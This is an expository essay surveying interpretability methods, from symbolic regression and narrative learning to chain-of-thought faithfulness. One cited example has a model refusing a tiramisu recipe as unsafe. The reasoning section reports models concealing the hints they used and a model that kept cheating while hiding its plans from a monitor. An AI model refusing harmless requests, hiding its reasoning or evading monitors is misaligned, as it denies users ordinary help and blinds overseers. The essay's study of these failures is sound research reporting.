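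A more drastic plan is to stop training weights and search only among algorithms that people can read. Supporters suspect that some program for general intelligence would be comprehensible in Flint's sense, down to its smallest parts. Nobody has shown that such a program exists. Even if one does, what it learns might be unreadable, as Wyeth expects of good learners.

Supporters accept that readable systems might take years to catch up with language models. One critic worries that a readable system would be better at improving itself because it could read its own code, which might make it harder to control.

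### Models that are equations

In physics and engineering, researchers already have methods that produce readable models. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, recommend symbolic regression, which searches for a simple equation that fits the data. In one version, a researcher supplies a library of possible terms and the program looks for the fewest that are enough. Given measurements of a falling ball and a library of powers of its speed v, for example, it might return

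acceleration = 9.8 − 0.02v²

A reader who knows some physics will recognise gravity and air resistance, and can work out that the ball will stop speeding up at about 22 metres per second, even if no ball in the data fell that fast.

Vinuesa and colleagues report that these methods have produced new, interpretable models of turbulent fluids and plasmas. The methods assume that an equation with a few terms can describe the system and that someone has found suitable variables. For a video of a pendulum, the useful variables are its angle and how fast the angle changes, not the brightness of each pixel. Researchers can train a network to compress each frame into two such numbers before they look for an equation.

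Vinuesa and colleagues would give up some accuracy for a simple mechanism. Galileo's principle of constant acceleration describes a falling feather badly, but it was sound, and physicists could later add air resistance to it. It is much less clear that a task like recognising dogs in photographs has such a principle.

### Models that are written instructions

*It's 2025* (Baker, 2025) describes narrative learning, in which the finished model is a set of instructions, written in English instead of equations, for sorting cases into two groups. One language model, the overseer, writes the instructions, and a cheaper one, the underling, applies them to each case. The overseer then receives the scores and a few cases that the underling got right and wrong, and revises the instructions. The process stops after three rounds without improvement. Three sets of instructions then decide each case by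 majority vote.

Language models already know a lot about who survived the *Titanic*, so Baker disguised the data. Passengers became medical patients, and in another dataset breast tumours became planets. Translated back, one set of instructions for the *Titanic* gives these rules, in order:

- Anyone with at least four siblings or spouses aboard died.
- Any male aged 3.33 or over who boarded at Southampton died.
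- Any female who boarded at Queenstown and paid less than 7.7 pounds died.
- Everyone else survived.

A person can apply these rules in seconds, which makes them simulatable, and can also see what is odd about them. For instance, they predict that a man who boarded at Cherbourg survived, perhaps because many passengers from Cherbourg travelled first class. The rules don't include the reason, so a reader has to find it elsewhere, as with the rule about asthma and pneumonia.

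Baker compared the method with seven baselines, including decision trees, linear models and a dummy model that always guesses the more common answer. He tested them on three real datasets and three that he created.

| Dataset | Best baseline | Narrative learning | Always guessing the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* survival | 77% | 78% | 46% |
| Breast cancer | 85% | 89% | 39% |
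| German credit | 71% | 68% | 69% |
| Espionage (made up) | 83% | 85% | 32% |
| Time travel insurance (made up) | 62% | 80% | 23% |
| Magic potions (made up) | 68% | 75% | 32% |

Narrative learning scores highest on five of the six datasets, but something seems to be wrong with these figures. About 63% of the tumours in the full breast cancer dataset are benign, so always answering "benign" should be right far more often than 39% of the time. The espionage data contain no noise and a straight line separates the two groups, yet logistic regression, which is designed to find such lines, gets only 68%. Baker also writes that narrative learning reached 100% on the potions data, but his table gives 75%. The test sets may have been very small or unusual, or he may have made a mistake in converting his scores to percentages. The comparison also leaves out models that nobody can read, so it doesn't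 show how much accuracy people give up for readable instructions.

The evidence about readability is weaker still. Baker measured the variety of words in the instructions, using a law that relates the number of different words, V, to the length of a text, n:

V(n) = k × n^β

A children's book has a β of about 0.5 to 0.6, and Shakespeare's plays about 0.8 to 0.9. Baker found no significant rise in β as language models improved, and concluded that the instructions will probably remain understandable for many years. But a long list of arbitrary thresholds can confuse readers even if it uses very few different words.

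Baker leaves tests with human readers for later. The most important would be to have people follow the instructions, then compare their answers with the underling's. The answers should agree for "aged 3.33 or over" but might not for a phrase like "unusually large". If they differed, the instructions would not be the whole model, because part of it would lie in how the underling interprets English.

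*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) keeps the neural network but builds it around a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. A language model chose the names, and it could have given fluent names to statistical patterns that no person would recognise. To check for this, a test uses the words that are unusually common in text carrying a given concept. For "moraine", "meltwater" and "crevasse", a person would probably suggest "glaciers". The machine-generated name has to fit the words at least as well as names that people come up with independently. This is a sensible safeguard for the labels, but it doesn't test whether a reader can follow how the model combines thousands of concepts.

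### Tools for thinking with a model

Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, leave the model as it is and change how people work with it. Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to draw a character from 40 numbers, where a plain image would need 4,096 pixel values. To make a font bolder, the tool calculates

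bolding vector = average of bold fonts − average of ordinary fonts

and adds some of this vector to the font's 40 numbers. If someone simply thickened the strokes of a capital A, the hole at the top would soon fill in. The tool moves the crossbar down to keep the hole open, as professional designers do, although nobody programmed this rule.

A difference between averages can also capture unintended traits. In the photographs used to train some face models, more women than men were smiling. If women make up 60% of the smiling faces but 40% of the rest, the smile vector also makes faces look more feminine. Carter and Nielsen report this effect in such models.

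Handing a problem over to a computer is different from using a computer to change how people think. In 1948 physicists found Feynman's diagrams baffling and preferred Schwinger's mathematically equivalent algebra, but they later came to see the diagrams as more powerful. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the two were informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent. A good interface may also seem strange at first, so early complaints from users are weak evidence against it.

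In the long term, Carter and Nielsen would judge these tools by whether artists use them to develop remarkable new styles and whether scientists use them to reach an understanding they couldn't have reached otherwise. A tool could meet the first criterion without making its model legible, since a designer could use the bolding slider for years and never notice the rule about holes. They concede that this rule is only implicit in their model, and would prefer an interface that made it explicit.

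Lee (2022), in *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind*, argues that designing such notation is part of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with people's values and goals. People mostly steer language models with written prompts, which have no control for making an answer slightly more specific. Lee uses the computer file as a model for something better. Office workers can move or delete a file without knowing how the computer stores it, and programmers can make files available without knowing what office workers will use them for. Lee wants a similar object for ideas, one that people could move around a screen, compare with other ideas and trace back to its source.

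He admits that these properties are vague and that he doesn't know what the object would look like. It would also have to correspond to something inside the model. If dragging two ideas together only rearranged the text on the screen, the interface would be convenient but would reveal nothing about how the model reasons.

*Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) describes a more definite design, in which a reader picks one token and follows it through the 12 layers of GPT-2, an early language model. In "the river burst its bank", the model starts from the same entry for "bank" as it would in a sentence about money. As later layers add information about the river, the token's position shifts, and the reader sees its path on a flat map. She can annotate the path, as medieval readers wrote in the margins of manuscripts. Benabdallah believes that people understand a system better by handling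 and annotating it than by being given explanations of it.

GPT-2 represents each token with 768 numbers and the map has only two dimensions, so tokens that are far apart in the model can land on the same spot. Benabdallah accepts that no picture is neutral and is designing a range of them, so that users can see how the choice of picture affects what they notice. This is a good way to raise questions, but to answer one, a reader would need to predict something from her notes, such as how the next word will change if someone moves "bank" back to where it started. When Benabdallah described the project, the prototype was unfinished and the workshops with users had not yet taken place.

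### Maps of what matters, and simpler stand-ins

Feature attribution is an older kind of interface with a much longer record. It gives each input a number for its importance, often shown by highlighting the pixels that supposedly decided how a network classified an image. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023), who had worked on such methods herself, describes a 2018 test in which she and her colleagues randomised the weights of a trained network. This made the network's predictions meaningless, but the highlighted images looked virtually the same as before, so the highlighting had little to do with what the network had learned.

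Some popular attribution methods divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Suppose a loan score rises by one point for every $10,000 of income, and the average income is $50,000. An applicant who earns $50,000 gets an attribution of zero for income, even though earning $10,000 more would raise her score by a point. She might wrongly conclude that her income doesn't affect the score.

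Kim reports a proof that methods of this general type can do no better than guessing at whether changing an input would change the prediction. Methods the proof doesn't cover did well on some datasets and badly on others, and nobody could tell in advance which. A better way to answer the applicant's question is to change the income and run the model again. Kim thinks researchers would have noticed the problem years earlier if they had started with a clear, measurable goal.

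Other tools give the reader a second, simpler model to explore. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes this as a general design pattern, the separate explanatory model. The complex model performs the task, and people use the simple one to explore what would happen in other cases. Existing software does some of this. LIME fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single prediction, and Microsoft's MimicExplainer imitates the complex model as a whole.

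Zhu and colleagues add rules for checking the copy. Engineers should state which cases it covers, compare the two models on those cases, check important subgroups separately and repeat the comparison when either model changes. Checking subgroups matters because an average can hide failures concentrated in one group. If a simple tree agrees with a bank's model on 97% of 10,000 applicants, it disagrees on 300. If those 300 all belong to a group of 400 self-employed applicants, the tree disagrees with the model on three-quarters of that group.

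Even if the simple model's outputs always matched the original's, the two could work differently, so the explanation could still be plausible without being faithful. It could also be faithful to a model that is wrong about the world. A good copy of the pneumonia model would repeat its mistake about asthma, which is why Zhu and colleagues require independent evidence for claims about the world. They also advise engineers to use one interpretable model for everything if it does the job well enough. They worked through the wider approach only in two invented cases, so nobody yet knows whether people learn more from systems built this way.

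### New words for machine concepts

An interface can only use concepts that its reader has or can learn. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Kim thinks the concepts of people and machines only partly overlap. She thinks AlphaGo used concepts that only machines have when it played move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, a move that still puzzles Go players. She compares these concepts with *jeong*, a Korean word for an affection that is less than love, more than liking and always slow to develop. To explain the word properly to a foreigner, she would have to say a great deal about Korean culture. Barez and colleagues note that interpretability researchers mostly study concepts people can readily understand and have hardly explored the ones that only machines have.

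*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for such concepts. A long description might also identify a concept, but people would have to repeat it every time, and they couldn't easily combine it with other words the way they combine "house" and "boat". An unfamiliar word also reminds people to check what it refers to, whereas someone who calls a neuron a "sentiment neuron" may forget to check whether it tracks what people mean by sentiment.

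Researchers teach a language model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and training only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The training examples pair requests that contain the word with answers that fit the intended meaning. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used.

One of their words was meant to make answers more varied. They tested it with a game in which Gemma, a small open model from Google, guesses a secret number from 1 to 9. Purely random guesses would find the number within ten tries 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. Adding the new word to the prompt made its guesses much more varied and sharply raised its chances.

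Another word stood for answers that Gemma rates highly. The researchers had Gemma rate its own answers out of five, and trained the word on the best and worst. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma's average rating was 3.8, compared with 3.2 for answers that were extremely "not good". Some of the "not good" answers were refusals to help. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma replied that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. A person can learn something from this about what Gemma rates poorly, though the difference in ratings is small.

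### Asking the model what a word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask Gemma what its new words meant. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the word's intended effect it reproduced:

share of the gap closed = (score with the description − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score)

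The new words closed 92% of the gap on average across seven concepts, such as flattery, brevity and deliberately wrong answers. Descriptions that another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire closed 83%, and the best one-word synonyms closed 39%.

Gemma's synonyms for a word that meant single-sentence answers surprisingly included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means brevity to both models but not to people.

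The test measures whether a description works on a model, so it can't establish that the description is legible to humans. "Lack", for example, works well but gives a human reader almost no information. The descriptions may also be less introspective than they seem. For a word that made Gemma overuse "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the model compiling the description simply based it on all the "likes" in Gemma's answers.

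Nearly all the concepts in this study were also human ones that the researchers had chosen. The main exception was the concept of an answer to which Gemini assigns an unusually high probability, for which people have no everyday word. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with a new word for them, compared with 28% when it was given five examples instead. Gemma therefore learned a concept from Gemini, but nobody checked whether people could learn it too. Researchers could test this by giving people Gemma's description of the word, showing them pairs of answers and asking which answer in each pair Gemini would give a higher probability.

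Later work has treated the method mainly as a way to control models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), for example, presents new words as a way to change a model's behaviour while training fewer parameters than fine-tuning does.

### Models as teachers

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want models to help people understand how the models work. They call a method agentic if the model tracks what the user knows, uses this to help over several turns of conversation, and leaves the user understanding the model better. They imagine a chess program that finds out which ideas a player has mastered, introduces a concept called "super_chess_37" and sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability. In the AlphaZero experiment, grandmasters had to work out the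 concepts from moves alone, so a tutor that could answer questions might well have helped.

The plan depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be unsuitable when a model might be deceptive and the stakes are high. They suggest that researchers could question such a model while changing its internal activations, and look for contradictions between its explanations and the observed effects. This would catch some false explanations, but only in parts of the network that the researchers already understood well enough to predict the effects.

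Conversations are also hard to study. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the resulting explanation depends on the path a conversation takes, which makes it difficult to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues raise the same problem and suggest asking the model for a written summary at the end that other people can criticise.

Michie's test avoids some of this difficulty because it scores what people can do after the conversation, regardless of how it went. One group would talk to the model, another would study examples for the same length of time, and both would then predict the model's behaviour on new cases without help. Testing people without help is important. Zhu and colleagues cite one study in which people did worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, and another in which a structured AI tutor improved learning.

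### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this text without a special interface. A model asked for 83 times 97 might write that 83 × 100 is 8,300, that 83 × 3 is 249, and that the difference is 8,051. A person can check every step. The text can also be part of the computation, because each new word depends on the text the model has already written. But the steps may be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

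*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an attempt to train models to write solutions that are easier to check. A large model learned to write solutions to school maths problems that would convince a much smaller model, the verifier. At other times it was trained to get wrong solutions past the verifier, which forced the verifier to become harder to fool. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the honest solutions, although the models weren't trained on human judgements, but they became worse at spotting errors in the deceptive ones.

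A model trained only for correct answers solved more problems than one trained for legibility, but its solutions were harder for people to check. The experiment tested whether readers could judge a solution, but did not establish whether the model had found its answer through the written steps.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested faithfulness more directly. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader of the written reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

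Arun Jose examined 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) and found that many drifted into reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a clear final answer. Illegible reasoning was more common on harder questions. When Jose made a model rely on only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped it reach correct answers. But when a model answered the same question many times, its more legible attempts were no more or less accurate than the others, so the role of the illegible text remains unclear.

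Training a model to correct its written reasoning can make that reasoning less trustworthy. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), researchers at OpenAI used one model to check the written reasoning of another as it wrote code. This caught cheating that was hard to detect from the code alone, because the second model often wrote that it planned to cheat. When the researchers penalised such plans during training, the model sometimes kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

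All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may have changed, but the reason for caution remains. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* warns that fluent rationales need not reflect the computation that produced an output, and training that rewards only the final answer doesn't specifically encourage rationales that do. Written reasoning is most useful when a task is too long for a model to do without it, because important steps then have to appear in the text. One check is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

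### Can explanations keep up?

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that all such efforts face a common limit, because models keep growing while people can take in only so much explanation. As models grow, an explanation of the same form must leave out more. A 500-word explanation has one word for every two million weights in a model with a billion weights, and one for every two billion in a model with a trillion.

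The arithmetic is correct, but an explanation doesn't have to grow with the size of what it explains. Sarkar himself points out that physicists describe flowing liquids with equations that ignore individual particles, and a bigger tank of water doesn't need longer equations. Vinuesa and colleagues similarly argue that people understand how to assemble an aircraft because they can divide the work into steps that each make sense, even though mastering the whole takes great expertise. Whether large models can be explained in these ways depends on whether they contain such regularities and divisions.

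Sarkar's argument seems right for complete accounts of a model, since larger models use more neurons in total for each token. It seems weaker for narrow questions, such as how a model makes verbs agree, which may involve only a tiny share of the model's neurons.

Human explanations also depend on narrow questions. An employee who is late can say that the bus didn't come, without describing the state of her brain. Her manager understands because both know she was supposed to arrive at nine. Sarkar suggests that users of very large models will need new ways to specify which part of the model's behaviour they are asking about, and several of the interfaces above could help them do this.

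Even then, people won't be able to answer some questions. To explain why a model behaves a certain way, someone may need to know what was in its training data. Sarkar calculates that one person, spending 30 seconds on each picture, would need more than 40 years to check the labels of the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. The datasets for large language models are far bigger, and companies often keep them private.

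Sarkar thinks that explanations will probably fail to keep up with the complexity of models, but that this matters less than it seems because people mostly use technology for mundane tasks. Few people want an explanation of a film recommendation. But he recognises that the same general-purpose model may suggest films to one person and help to diagnose another. The patient still needs an explanation, even if most other uses are trivial. Explanations also take extra computation, which companies usually charge for, so Sarkar warns that only wealthier users could end up being able to afford them.
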